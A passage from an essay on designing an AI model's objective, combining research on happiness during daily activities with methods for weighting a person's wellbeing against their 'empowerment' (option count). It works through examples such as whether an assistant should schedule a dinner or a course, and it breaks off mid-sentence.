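Comparisons within leisure are less settled. Bone and colleagues compared eight kinds of activity with known health benefits, using ratings from 11,144 people and adjusting for who took part and in what circumstances. Happiness was highest for what they call receptive arts, such as listening to music or visiting a museum. It was lower for reading and volunteering, and only average for socializing, which surprised them. They suggest that the socializing category is too broad, because it includes hosting parties, attending meetings and arguing with relatives. An activity that is average among eight mostly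 pleasant pastimes could also still rank near the top among all activities, so this result doesn't conflict much with the earlier surveys.

During physical exercise, people in the same data report moderate happiness, little sadness, and more tiredness and pain than during any other listed activity. Whether exercise scores higher than socializing therefore depends on which feelings the formula includes. Net affect in the Princeton survey subtracts pain, even though sore muscles after a run may be part of what the runner wanted.

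Folk, Henninger and Dunn (2026), in *What does a good day look like?*, used another question from the module, about whether yesterday felt better than a typical day of the same kind. They trained a machine-learning model on the time people spent on more than 100 activities in 2013 and 2021. It distinguished better days from typical ones with about 62% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2021 people averaged 59 minutes of socializing on better days and 28 on typical ones, although the association levelled off after two hours. They spent less time on relaxing and leisure, a category that includes television, on better days (239 minutes against 280). This is a reason not to treat all leisure alike, as an assistant might if it learned only that free time is good.

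Asking about meaning changes the ranking of activities more than any change of sample does. In FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday*, which also uses the 2021 data, caring for and being with other people rated highest, work rated near the middle, and relaxing and leisure came last. The Christian Post's *Adults happiest when spending time with kids* reports an Institute for Family Studies analysis of adults aged 25 to 50. They gave the top rating for meaning to 56% of activity time with children present, compared with 37% of time with other people. A term that counted only happiness would miss these differences in meaning, which matter most to those who think welfare includes more than feelings.

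Almost all of these figures are American. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* (2013) notes that researchers had used the original DRM mainly with small convenience samples in richer countries, and it tested a shorter version in seven countries. An assistant's designer should be wary of applying a score for dinner measured in Texas to places where dinner is a different sort of occasion.

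### Diaries and general opinions disagree

Asking people how much they like each activity would be much cheaper than collecting diaries. When the economist Thomas Juster did this in an earlier survey, child care and work ranked near the top. To see whether diaries give the same answer, Krueger and colleagues asked 252 Texan women similar questions and compared the results with enjoyment ratings from the DRM study.

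| Activity | Rank in diaries | Rank when asked in general |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing after work | 1 | 7 |
| Relaxing | 2 | 1 |
| Dinner | 3 | 3 |
| Television | 5 | 6 |
| Child care | 9 | 2 |
| Housework | 10 | 12 |
| Working | 11 | 8 |
| Commuting to work | 13 | 13 |

Across all 13 activities, the rankings from general opinions and from diaries correlate at 0.69, so general opinions are somewhat informative. But an assistant that relied on them would choose wrongly in some of the cases that matter most here. For example, it would favour an hour of child care over an hour with friends, although time with friends ranks higher in the diaries.

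Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of memory each question draws on. People answer a general question with a belief ("I enjoy my kids") and a question about yesterday evening with an event ("but they were a pain last night"). They may also hesitate to tell an interviewer that they dislike looking after their children.

The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table because different women answered the two surveys, and the general question was about "socializing with friends", which doesn't exactly match the diary category. Better evidence comes from British couples who in 1986 answered general questions and also kept a diary for five days. How much they said they generally liked looking after children explained only 11% of the differences in how much they enjoyed it in their diaries, and the figure for cooking was 10%.

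Drivers of luxury cars think they generally feel much better at the wheel than drivers of cheap cars do. In diaries, the car made a difference to how people felt only when they were driving for fun, which was 2% of driving episodes. During the other episodes, they were presumably thinking about something other than the car.

### How well recall matches the moment

The DRM relies on people's memory of the previous day. Kahneman and colleagues first checked it against an older experience-sampling study of different people. In both studies, tiredness fell until about noon and then rose. Most people would guess that tiredness rises steadily through the day, so respondents relying on general beliefs would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The match supports the DRM's results for an average day, though it can't show whether any individual remembered correctly.

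Krueger and colleagues report a more demanding test, in which 168 workers in New York State answered six prompts a day for three days and later described the same days in a Princeton-style interview. How well the answers agreed depends on what one compares:

- **Single moments.** By chance, 105 moments came up in both surveys. The two ratings correlated between 0.41 (happiness) and 0.54 (pain).
- **People.** Each person's average over the three days correlated between 0.75 and 0.86, and above 0.9 after a correction for the small number of moments sampled.
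- **Activities.** The U-indices of activities correlated at 0.83.

For a table of activity scores, the last figure is the relevant one, and 0.83 is good. The individual entries are less reassuring.

| Activity | U-index, asked in the moment | U-index, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| Travel | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| Recreation | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| Housework | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Socializing | 8.8% | 7.6% |
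| Eating and drinking | 8.0% | 4.3% |

People recalled work and travel almost exactly as they had reported them at the time, but they remembered recreation and meals as more pleasant. Recreation scored 4.3 percentage points higher than work in the moment and 8.8 points higher when recalled a day later. Some of these activities have as few as 45 recalled episodes, so the doubling could partly be noise. If it is real, a wellbeing term that used recalled ratings would overvalue recreation relative to work.

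Other comparisons are mixed. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* describes a study of 94 working women by Dockray and colleagues, in which the two methods gave very similar profiles over the day and correlated between 0.58 and 0.90 across people after correcting for measurement error. But *Just how miserable is work?* (2019), a meta-analysis of feelings at work and elsewhere, reports that the few other studies comparing the methods have not confirmed that the two are equivalent. Its hypothesis was that work would look better, relative to the rest of life, in experience sampling than in the DRM, and the gap in the New York data is in that direction.

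### Adding moments into a total

Both scores add up pieces of a day rather than relying on people's ratings of the whole day, because people are bad at this kind of sum. In an experiment that Kahneman and Krueger describe, participants held a hand in water at 14°C and rated their pain from 0 to 14. Average pain reached 8.4 after a minute, then fell to about 6.5 over another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Looking back, participants ignored how long the pain had lasted and gave great weight to its peak and its end. If remembered pain were the average of its peak and its end, the first minute alone would score 8.4 and the full 90 seconds 7.45, although the full 90 seconds includes all the pain of the first minute and more.

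Adding up moments avoids this, but it needs a justification of its own. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin supplied one in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They start from a record of how good or bad each moment feels, with zero for neutral, and ask how to rank whole stretches of experience. They set three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch changes nothing.
- Making a moment feel better never makes the total worse.
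- Replacing part of a period with something better overall makes the whole period better, whatever the rest of it contains.

They prove that a ranking meets all three exactly when it follows a sum over time,

$$\text{total} = \int v(u(t))\, dt, \qquad v(0) = 0$$

where $u(t)$ is how the moment $t$ feels and $v$ is a conversion that never falls as $u$ rises.

The theorem permits adding up moments once they are on the right scale, but it doesn't establish that a survey's 0-to-6 ratings are already on that scale. Using net affect means assuming that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 5 to 6. The U-index in effect converts the ratings more crudely, to zero for any pleasant moment and minus one for any unpleasant one.

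The neutral point also matters, but only if the number of waking hours can change. Suppose the person in the constructed day gets up an hour earlier and spends that hour on a morning commute. If zero net affect is neutral, the day's total rises from 49.18 to 51.27, because even commuting scores 2.09, while the average falls from 3.07 to 3.02. An assistant that maximized the total would favor the earlier start, but one that maximized the average would not. With the waking day fixed at 16 hours, the two would agree.

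The third condition, that the value of one part of the day doesn't depend on the rest, is the hardest to meet. Krueger and colleagues rely on a similar assumption from Juster's work, that people's enjoyment of an activity doesn't depend on how much time they spend on other activities. The product of one activity can be enjoyed during another, so the pleasure of a well-cooked meal counts towards dinner and not cooking. Moods that carry over are harder to assign, and Krueger and colleagues name exercise as a possible exception to the assumption. In the Princeton survey, happiness rose as a workout approached and faded gradually afterwards. A diary of the whole day still includes the good mood after exercise, but records it under whatever the person did next.

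## From average ratings to the effect of an extra hour

To decide what to suggest for a person's Thursday evening, an assistant needs to know how much one more hour of an activity would add to that person's wellbeing, which economists call the hour's *marginal value*. A table of activity scores from surveys doesn't provide this, because the scores are averages of how people felt during hours they had mostly chosen for themselves.

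### An average of 5 with nothing left to gain

In a constructed case, someone spends three hours with friends and rates them 6, 5 and 4 on the 0-to-6 scale, an average of 5. By the fourth hour the conversation is flagging, and that hour would rate 3. It would replace an hour of reading in bed that would have rated 2.5, and the late night would take 0.1 off each of five hours the next morning. The effect of the extra hour is

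$$\Delta = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{replaced}} + \text{changes in other hours} = 3 - 2.5 - (5 \times 0.1) = 0$$

An assistant that relied on the average would use 5 instead of 3 and leave out the next morning, so it would expect a gain of 2.5.

We would also expect a marginal gain near zero for anyone who already spends their time well. If another hour with friends felt better than the hour of reading it replaced, they would already have switched, and they would keep switching until the last hour of each activity was worth about the same, though the average ratings could still be far apart.

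This may help with a puzzle that the economist Erik Hurst raised in *Thoughts on "National Time Accounting"* (2009). He notes that working-age Americans watched 16.4 hours of television a week, with a U-index of 18.1%, but listened to music for only 0.2 hours, with a U-index of zero. Hurst concluded that either people are persistently irrational or the U-index doesn't capture what it should. It is also possible that twelve minutes of music a week is delightful but a second hour would be dull.

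Real people do misjudge their time, so an assistant may well find improvements. The averages just don't tell it where they are.

### Who does an activity, and when

People mostly do what they like, and a survey can only cover what they did. Hurst illustrates this problem with three imaginary people, whose unpleasantness scores run from 0 to 100. The scores in brackets are for activities the person avoids, so the survey never records them.

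| Activity | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | True average | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 8 | (17) | (14) | 13 | 8 |
| Walking | (18) | 8 | (16) | 14 | 8 |
| Television | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Television is the least unpleasant of the three activities for the group as a whole, but it ranks worst in the survey. An assistant that relied on the survey would send the first person out for a walk, replacing an hour that scores 9 with one that scores 18.

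Comparing each person's hours only with their own other hours removes some of the distortion. When Krueger tried this, the order of common activities stayed mostly the same, but this method can greatly change the size of the gaps between them. Hurst points out that in the national time accounts it cut the difference in U-index between television and exercise from 10.7 percentage points to 3.8. An assistant needs to know the size of the gaps as well as the order, because it has to weigh the benefit of exercise against a drive to the gym. The method can't help with Hurst's first person, who never goes for a walk and so has no walks to compare.

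The same person also does different things at different moments. Hurst suspects that television scores badly partly because people watch it late in the day, when they are tired. Maxime Taquet, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) followed more than 28,000 people through a smartphone app for *Hedonism and the Choice of Everyday Activities*. People tended to move on to something that lifted their mood, such as sport, when they felt low, and were more likely to take on something useful but less pleasant, such as housework, when they felt good.

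Suppose someone's mood rises from 2 to 4 during a run and falls from 5 to 4 while ironing. A diary gives both activities a score of 4, so the averages hide the difference in their effects. In Hurst's example, by contrast, the averages make activities look better than they would be for people who avoid them. These errors distort the scores in different ways, so an assistant could not fix both by lowering every score by the same amount.

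### How much free time is enough

The fourth hour in the constructed case was worth less than the first. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, looked for the same pattern in people's total free time. They began with 13,639 working Americans who had reported their free time on workdays and their satisfaction with life. Satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours and then levelled off.

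Their second dataset was the American Time Use Survey for 2012 and 2013, with 21,736 people, including many without jobs. They counted an activity as free time if at least 90% of a separate group of raters did so. Respondents placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). Up to about 3.4 hours of free time, each extra hour was associated with a rating 0.07 steps higher, and beyond that with a rating 0.04 steps lower.

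These effects are small. Going from no free time to 3.4 hours corresponds to less than a quarter of a step on the ladder, while married people stood more than half a step above unmarried people after adjustment for income and other factors. Free time alone accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. Part of the reason may be that people rated their whole lives but described only one day in the diary, so an overworked nurse who described a day off counts as having plenty of free time.

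The pattern depended on the type of free time. Time alone followed the same rise and fall, but Sharif and colleagues found a steady increase of 0.03 steps per hour for social time, with no significant downturn. Time on activities that the raters considered productive, such as hobbies and exercise, also showed no significant downturn.

None of this shows that free time causes the difference. Sharif and colleagues say that people with depression may drop their obligations and so end up with a lot of free time. The team therefore ran two experiments. They considered it infeasible to change people's actual hours, so they asked participants to imagine a different life.

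In the first study, 2,565 people imagined having 15 minutes, 3.5 hours or 7 hours of free time every day for at least six months. They predicted wellbeing of 5.52, 6.00 and 5.88 respectively on a 7-point scale, though the drop between 3.5 and 7 hours was only marginally significant. In the second study, with 4,046 people, going from 3.5 to 7 hours lowered predicted wellbeing from 5.30 to 4.90 if the time was unproductive, and raised it slightly, from 6.08 to 6.20, if it was productive.

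The second result is less informative than it looks, because people in the unproductive condition were told to imagine time they would consider wasted. Both experiments also measure what people believe about free time, and diaries have contradicted such beliefs before, as with the drivers of luxury cars.

Ratings of actual leisure support the same conclusion. In *Not all leisure is created equal*, Gautham, Hetschko and Howley (2024) studied happiness in 21,728 leisure episodes from the American survey. People with more total leisure were less happy during each episode, and they enjoyed an activity less if they had already done it that day.

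Gautham and colleagues were mainly interested in income. They found that a doubling of family income went with a rise in happiness during leisure of 4% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much ratings vary). About three quarters of this association remained after they adjusted for the amount of leisure, who the person was with and which of 82 activities they were doing. Happiness during leisure rose with income only in the poorer part of the population. They suggest that people keep worrying about money in their free time, and they found that stress during the day and position on the life ladder together accounted for most of the association. The stress result is fairly direct evidence for this explanation, but the ladder result is weaker evidence because people can rate their lives highly for many reasons besides having no money worries. If the explanation is right, an assistant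 might improve a poor person's evening more by sorting out an unpaid bill than by choosing a better activity.

### Days without work

Unemployment gives people many extra hours at once, so it is a rough test of what average scores can predict. *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009) used the Day Reconstruction Method with 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in and around Berlin and Magdeburg. Its ratings ran from 0 to 10, so its net affect scores aren't comparable with the American ones.

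| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.11 | 4.58 |
| Net affect | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| U-index | 15% | 17% |
| Net affect on weekdays | 4.00 | 4.14 |
| Net affect on Sundays | 5.58 | 4.68 |

The unemployed rated their lives far lower than the employed did, but their days felt about as good. Knabe and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. If the employed kept their timetable but felt as the unemployed do in each activity outside work, their net affect would fall by 0.45, which is the *saddening effect*. Switching to the timetable of the unemployed, which replaces work with more pleasant activities, would then raise net affect by 0.46.

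Their figures can also be used to test the predictions of an assistant that relies on average ratings. Scoring the unemployed group's timetable with the employed group's ratings of each activity gives a net affect of about 5.0 for the day. The assistant would therefore expect net affect to rise by about 0.8 when work disappears, but the unemployed reported almost the same net affect as the employed. They enjoyed television, meals and reading less than employed people did. Diminishing returns may explain some of this shortfall, but the two groups contain different people, and losing a job also brings less money and worse prospects.

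In *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, Krueger and Mueller (2012) dealt with the first of these problems by following the same people over time. Their New Jersey sample had 4,465 unemployed workers, of whom 271 found full-time jobs during the study. When people went back to work, their sadness fell by 0.61 points on the 0-to-6 scale and showed no clear trend over the next 15 weeks. Happiness rose by 0.95 points, though that estimate was much less certain.

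Krueger and Mueller suggest that the German study may have missed the difference because its questionnaire didn't ask about sadness or pain. That objection seems reasonable, and Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, partly support it. They reanalysed the American survey and found that the unemployed were sadder and in more pain, but that the overall answer depends heavily on which wellbeing measure is used and who counts as unemployed.

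Following the same people still doesn't isolate the value of an hour, because a new job changes a person's income and standing as well as their timetable. Krueger and Mueller list diminishing returns as only one possible reason the unemployed are sadder during leisure, along with having little money to spend on it and having time to think about their predicament.

Expectations about finding work also matter. *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025) used more than 23,000 monthly observations. Unemployed people who expected to find work again were more satisfied with their leisure than when they had a job, while those with poor prospects had especially large losses in life satisfaction. A free afternoon may be more enjoyable for someone who starts a new job next month than for someone who has stopped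 getting interviews.

### Free time that other people share

Part of the value of a free hour depends on who else is free. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, found that unemployed Americans' wellbeing rose at weekends about as much as workers' did, even though they had no job to take a break from. Young and Lim attribute much of this rise to both groups spending more time with other people at weekends.

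The German figures fit less well. Net affect there was 1.58 points higher on Sundays than on weekdays for the employed, but only 0.54 points higher for the unemployed. The second figure is rough because only 63 unemployed people described a Sunday. More recent British evidence also suggests that company matters. In *Social contacts, unemployment, and experienced well-being*, Hoang and Knabe (2025) report that the unemployed feel worse than the employed during the same activities partly because they are more often alone. They see family and friends slightly more, but they have no colleagues.

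The high score for socializing comes from hours when friends were available, most of them in the evening or at the weekend, which limits how an assistant can use it. If an assistant clears a person's Tuesday afternoon, their friends will still be at work. It would do better to find the one evening when four friends are all free, even if the total amount of free time stays the same. The other friends would benefit from that evening too, which a wellbeing term for a single person leaves out.

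### How far apart the answers are

Averaging ratings, as net affect does, assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same, but the answers establish only an order. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that comparisons of average happiness can therefore often be reversed by spacing the answers differently.

A constructed example shows how. Suppose that feelings at a party follow a bell curve with mean 4.0 and standard deviation 1.5, because some people love parties and others hate them. Feelings while reading have mean 4.3 and standard deviation 0.5. Reading wins on average. Now stretch the top of the scale, replacing each value $x$ with $e^{cx}$, where a larger $c$ means more stretching. This keeps every individual feeling in the same order. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is

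$$E\left[e^{cX}\right] = e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The exponent is $4c + 1.125c^2$ for the party and $4.3c + 0.125c^2$ for reading, so the party ranks higher whenever $c$ is above 0.3. The party's wider spread now helps it because its best moments count for more. Bond and Lang show that, under the usual bell-curve assumption, this kind of stretching can reverse the order of any two groups whose spreads differ. They used such transformations to reverse several well-known findings about happiness.

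One reply is that the stretching has to be plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argue that reversals generally require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. In the constructed example, the party overtakes reading only if going from 5 to 6 is worth about 4.5 times as much as going from 0 to 1, which many people would find hard to believe. But many leisure activities have similar averages, and a mild stretch would be enough to reverse their order.

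Another reply is to compare medians, as Le-Yu Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. The median is the middle person's feeling, and stretching the scale cannot change which of two medians is higher. Reading would still rank higher in the example. But medians don't add up across the hours of a day, so they are of limited use to an assistant that must weigh a better evening against a worse morning.

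The U-index avoids some of the difficulty because it depends only on which feeling was strongest. Knabe and colleagues report two objections, from the economists Richard Layard and George Loewenstein. Layard points out that one person may use high numbers freely for good feelings and another for bad ones, which would give them different U-indices even if they felt the same. Loewenstein adds that wording matters, because if a questionnaire replaced "happy" with "ecstatic", people would give that feeling lower ratings and more of their time would count as unpleasant.

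### What a usable estimate needs

To estimate what an extra hour does for one person, an assistant would need frequent ratings from that person. Lawes, Hetschko and Schöb (2023) note in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* that yearly surveys cannot separate the immediate effect of losing a job from changes that began before it. An assistant would have the same problem if a person rated their week every Sunday. Hurst also considers asking people how much they would enjoy things they don't do, but their answers would rely on the general beliefs that diaries were meant to avoid.

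Repeated ratings don't remove the effects of mood and timing, so experiments are needed. With the person's consent, an assistant could toss a coin to choose between two suggestions for a free evening, such as seeing a friend or going to the gym. It should then compare the evenings by what it suggested, regardless of what the person did. If it included only the evenings when the person followed the suggestion, their mood would again influence which evenings were compared.

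The difficulty is the number of evenings this takes. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable comparison needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations of each option, where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. In the earlier example, swapping an hour of commuting for an hour with friends changed that hour's rating by 1.72 points. If ratings of single hours have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 12 observations of each option would be enough. But the same swap changed the whole day's average by only 0.11 points. If daily averages have a standard deviation of 1, detecting this change would take about 1,300 days of each option, or more than seven years in all.

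An assistant can therefore learn fairly quickly how an hour feels to someone, but not how it affects the rest of their day. To estimate that effect, it would have to combine data from many people, starting from the average effect in similar experiments and adjusting it as that person's own ratings come in. The estimate would depend on how similar those people are.

Any such estimate needs a margin of error, and the assistant has to take that margin into account when it acts. If it estimates that an evening with friends would add 0.4 points, give or take 0.9, it has no good reason to steer the person either way. This will probably be the usual result when the choice is between two fairly pleasant evenings. The margin should also allow for the possibility that the steps on the rating scale are unequal, for example by checking whether the preferred option stays ahead when the top step is worth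 two or three times the bottom one.

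## Ways of combining an option count with a wellbeing term

An assistant with a good estimate of how an evening would feel still has to weigh wellbeing, measured in points on a rating scale, against empowerment, measured in bits. A designer can maximize a weighted sum of the two, require a minimum level of one and maximize the other, give one strict priority and use the other to break ties, or apply each to a different stretch of time. All four methods can give leisure some credit, but they can lead to different decisions about whether a particular dinner should happen.

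### A price for enjoyment

The weighted sum is the most direct form:

$$\text{score} = \mathfrak{E} + \lambda W, \qquad W = \sum_j h_j\, r_j$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}$ is the person's empowerment, $h_j$ is the length of activity $j$ in hours, and $r_j is the rating the person would give it. $W$ is therefore in point-hours, so two hours rated 3 come to 6 point-hours. The weight $\lambda$ sets how many bits one point-hour is worth.

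In the constructed Thursday case, the bookkeeping course left the person with 6 bits and dinner with friends left 5. Suppose each lasts four hours, and the person would rate the course 2.5 and the dinner 4.5 on the 0-to-6 scale.

$$\text{course: } 6 + 10\lambda \qquad \text{dinner: } 5 + 18\lambda$$

The dinner wins once $8\lambda$ exceeds 1, which means once $\lambda$ is above 1/8 bit per point-hour.

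This threshold depends on the survey's scale. If the designer switched to a 0-to-10 scale and the person stretched their answers in proportion, the gap of 8 point-hours would become 13.3 and the threshold would fall to 0.075. An assistant with $\lambda = 0.1$ would then recommend the course under the old survey and the dinner under the new one, although neither evening would feel any different to the person. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.6 would correct for this, but only if people do stretch their answers in proportion.

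The number of bits also depends on which outcomes the designer distinguishes. The course added one bit because it gave the person a yes-or-no decision about a local shop's accounts. If the designer also distinguishes four workloads the person could agree to, there are five outcomes instead of two, so the course adds $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, and the threshold rises to 0.29.

A third choice is how often to count each term. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the reward at every step, so an option is counted for as long as it stays open, while a dinner is counted once. If the decision about the accounts stays open for four weeks and the assistant scores each week separately, the course gains 4 bits and the dinner needs a $\lambda$ above 0.5 to outscore it. A designer who took $\lambda$ from the one-off calculation would undervalue leisure by a factor of four.

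Suppose the assistant now plans three evenings. Each dinner still brings 8 point-hours more than the class it replaces, but the first reduces the option term by 1 bit, the second by a further 1.5 and the third by a further 2, because each missed class does more damage than the last. At $\lambda = 0.2$ a dinner is worth 1.6 bits, so the assistant arranges two. Any $\lambda$ between 0.1875 and 0.25 gives the same answer.

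The assistant arranges dinners on only some evenings because each additional dinner reduces the option term by more than the last. If every dinner reduced it by 1 bit, the same assistant would arrange dinners on all three evenings, and one with $\lambda = 0.1$ would arrange none. The number of dinners also depends on how much each one adds to wellbeing, so $\lambda = 0.2$ does not always produce two. If seeing the same friends again cut the second dinner's gain to 7 point-hours, that dinner would be worth only 1.4 bits and the assistant would stop at one.

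### Tuning a weight in a landing game

Du and colleagues had to choose a weight of this kind for human players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. They trained a copilot that could override the player's inputs. The copilot earned a reward for landing between the flags, but it wasn't given their location and could infer it only from the player's last 20 inputs.

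One version of the copilot also received an empowerment bonus. Computing true empowerment takes too long during play, so Du and colleagues had the copilot simulate ten random flights from each position and used the variance of their end positions as a rough substitute.

Initial tests with simulated pilots covered weights on this bonus from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with that weight.

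| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways only | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Then 20 people played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the empowerment term and 33% with it. Du and colleagues don't report how well the same people did alone, so the study doesn't show how much either copilot helped. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the empowerment term made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but weakened their control over moving left and right, even though the term is meant to measure control.

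The hovering that Zhao cited came from setting the weight too high. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell treated this as an ordinary tuning problem, since nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings. Zhao replied that it shows human empowerment is not safe to maximize. Both points seem right. A good weight existed, but it lay near the middle of a range spanning six powers of ten, and a designer who assumed that more empowerment is better would have missed it.

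Du and colleagues' weight of 0.001 doesn't transfer to evenings, because its units are game points and variance. They put it on empowerment and not on the task reward, so it corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1,000 in those units.

The method doesn't transfer easily either. Du and colleagues could find the best weight by counting landings. A designer who tuned $\lambda$ to get the highest reported mood would keep raising it, and one who tuned it to preserve the most options would set it to zero. A more promising method is to ask people after a few months which version of the assistant they would keep, although their answers would reflect their memories and general opinions as well as how their evenings felt.

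### Reward and empowerment in one equation

In Lunar Lander the bonus was an addition to an existing method. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, built both quantities into the basic equation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. Their agent, which raises its own empowerment and not another's, chooses a way of acting $\pi$ to maximize

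$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(\alpha\, R(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two weights. Only their ratio affects what the agent does, so $\alpha/\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$. The fraction is the probability someone would assign to the action after seeing its result, divided by the action's probability beforehand. For an agent that picks at random in the eight-door corridor, the fraction is 1 divided by 1/8, or 8, and its logarithm is 3 bits.

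Leibfried and colleagues proved that, as long as the rewards are bounded, this objective gives every state a single best achievable value, and that a step-by-step calculation converges on it. This was not obvious, because the empowerment part depends on the agent's behaviour and the best behaviour depends on the empowerment part. In a small grid, pure empowerment gave high values to open areas and low values to corners and dead ends, while pure reward gave high values to squares near the goal. Intermediate weights produced maps that fell between these two patterns.

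The logarithm in this version measures the agent's actual behaviour, so it corresponds to effective empowerment, and a habit that never varies adds nothing. Leibfried and colleagues also describe a second version, in which the agent computes each state's empowerment in advance and adds it to the reward as a fixed bonus. The second version looks better for leisure, since a person who has dinner with the same friends every Thursday would not lose credit for being predictable.

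Leibfried and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum-balancing tasks, and one or the other helped on some harder tasks, such as walking with a humanoid body. Neither consistently beat soft actor-critic, the strongest of the standard methods they compared. They expected this, because a task may give high rewards in states with low empowerment, which makes the two signals "partially conflicting". A pleasant evening that opens no new options is such a state. The proof shows that the combined problem has a solution for any weights, but not how to choose them.

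Leibfried and colleagues suggest that future work could change the balance during training, which might improve final performance. They expect empowerment to be especially useful at the start, when the agent still acts poorly. The nearest equivalent for a person might be a $\lambda$ that rises with age, so that an assistant protects options for a student and mostly protects wellbeing for a pensioner, though many students would object to this.

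### Floors and strict priority

A designer who doesn't want to set an exchange rate can use a floor instead. One version maximizes wellbeing as long as the person keeps enough options:

$$\max W \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathfrak{E} \ge \mathfrak{E}_{\min}$$

The reverse is to maximize empowerment while keeping wellbeing above some minimum $W_{\min}$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding omitted attributes constant, which is similar to setting this minimum at the person's current level of leisure.

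Strict priority goes further. If empowerment comes first, plan $x$ beats plan $y$ when

$$\mathfrak{E}(x) > \mathfrak{E}(y), \quad \text{or} \quad \mathfrak{E}(x) = \mathfrak{E}(y) \ \text{ and } \ W(x) > W(y)$$

These rules rank the course and the dinner differently in the Thursday case, where the course has 6 bits and 10 point-hours and the dinner has 5 bits and 18 point-hours.

| Rule | Minimum | Choice |
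|---|---|---|
| Maximize wellbeing above an empowerment floor | 5 bits | Dinner |
| Maximize wellbeing above an empowerment floor | 5.5 bits | Course |
| Maximize empowerment above a wellbeing floor | 10 point-hours | Course |
| Maximize empowerment above a wellbeing floor | 15 point-hours | Dinner |
| Empowerment first, wellbeing breaks ties | None | Course |
| Wellbeing first, empowerment breaks ties | None | Dinner |

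An advantage of an empowerment floor over the weighted sum is that switching from a 0-to-6 survey to a 0-to-10 one doesn't change the choice, because multiplying every rating by the same number keeps the evenings in the same order. However, the floor is still measured in bits and still depends on how finely the designer describes the future.

Floors can also produce mixtures that no weight can. Suppose the course gives its certificate only to people who attend almost every class. The first missed class then reduces the option count most, so the first dinner removes 2 bits and the second only 1, while each still adds 8 point-hours. The best plan has no dinners when $\lambda$ is below 0.1875 and two when it is above. One dinner is not best at any $\lambda$, but a floor that allows a loss of up to 2.5 bits gives exactly one.

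A floor forces the assistant to reject any plan that falls even slightly below it. If the floor is 5 bits, or 32 end states, the assistant must turn down a sister's wedding dinner that leaves 31 (4.95 bits). Above the floor, extra options have no value, so the assistant would give up any number of them for a slightly better evening. The designer also has to decide what the assistant should do when every plan falls below the floor, as may happen to someone who has just lost their job.

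Strict priority has a similar problem everywhere, not just at one edge. If empowerment comes first, wellbeing only breaks exact ties, which will be rare because almost any two evenings leave a person with slightly different options. Leisure would then count for little more than it did without the wellbeing term. If wellbeing comes first, a rating of 4.51 beats one of 4.50 however many options are lost, although no survey can measure a difference that small.

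An obvious repair is to treat close ratings as tied, but this can send the assistant round in circles. In another constructed case, three evenings of equal length have these scores, and the assistant counts ratings within 0.5 of each other as a tie:

| Evening | Rating | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 4.5 | 5 bits |
| Film club | 4.2 | 5.5 bits |
| Course | 3.9 | 6 bits |

The assistant prefers film club to dinner because their ratings tie and film club leaves more options. It prefers the course to film club for the same reason. But it prefers dinner to the course, because dinner's rating is 0.6 higher, which is too large a gap to count as a tie. Whichever evening it has booked, it would rather switch to another. A weighted sum avoids this cycle because it gives each evening a single number.

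### Values for the near term, options for the long term

Cannell accepted that empowerment is a good proxy only for the long-term part of what people value, beyond "some reasonable future time cutoff". To account for short-term pleasures, he proposed using a model of human values learned from data. He said in his replies that this is why his essay's title includes "almost".

The long-term half depends on a claim about convergence. Cannell wrote that there is some measure of power, $P$, for which

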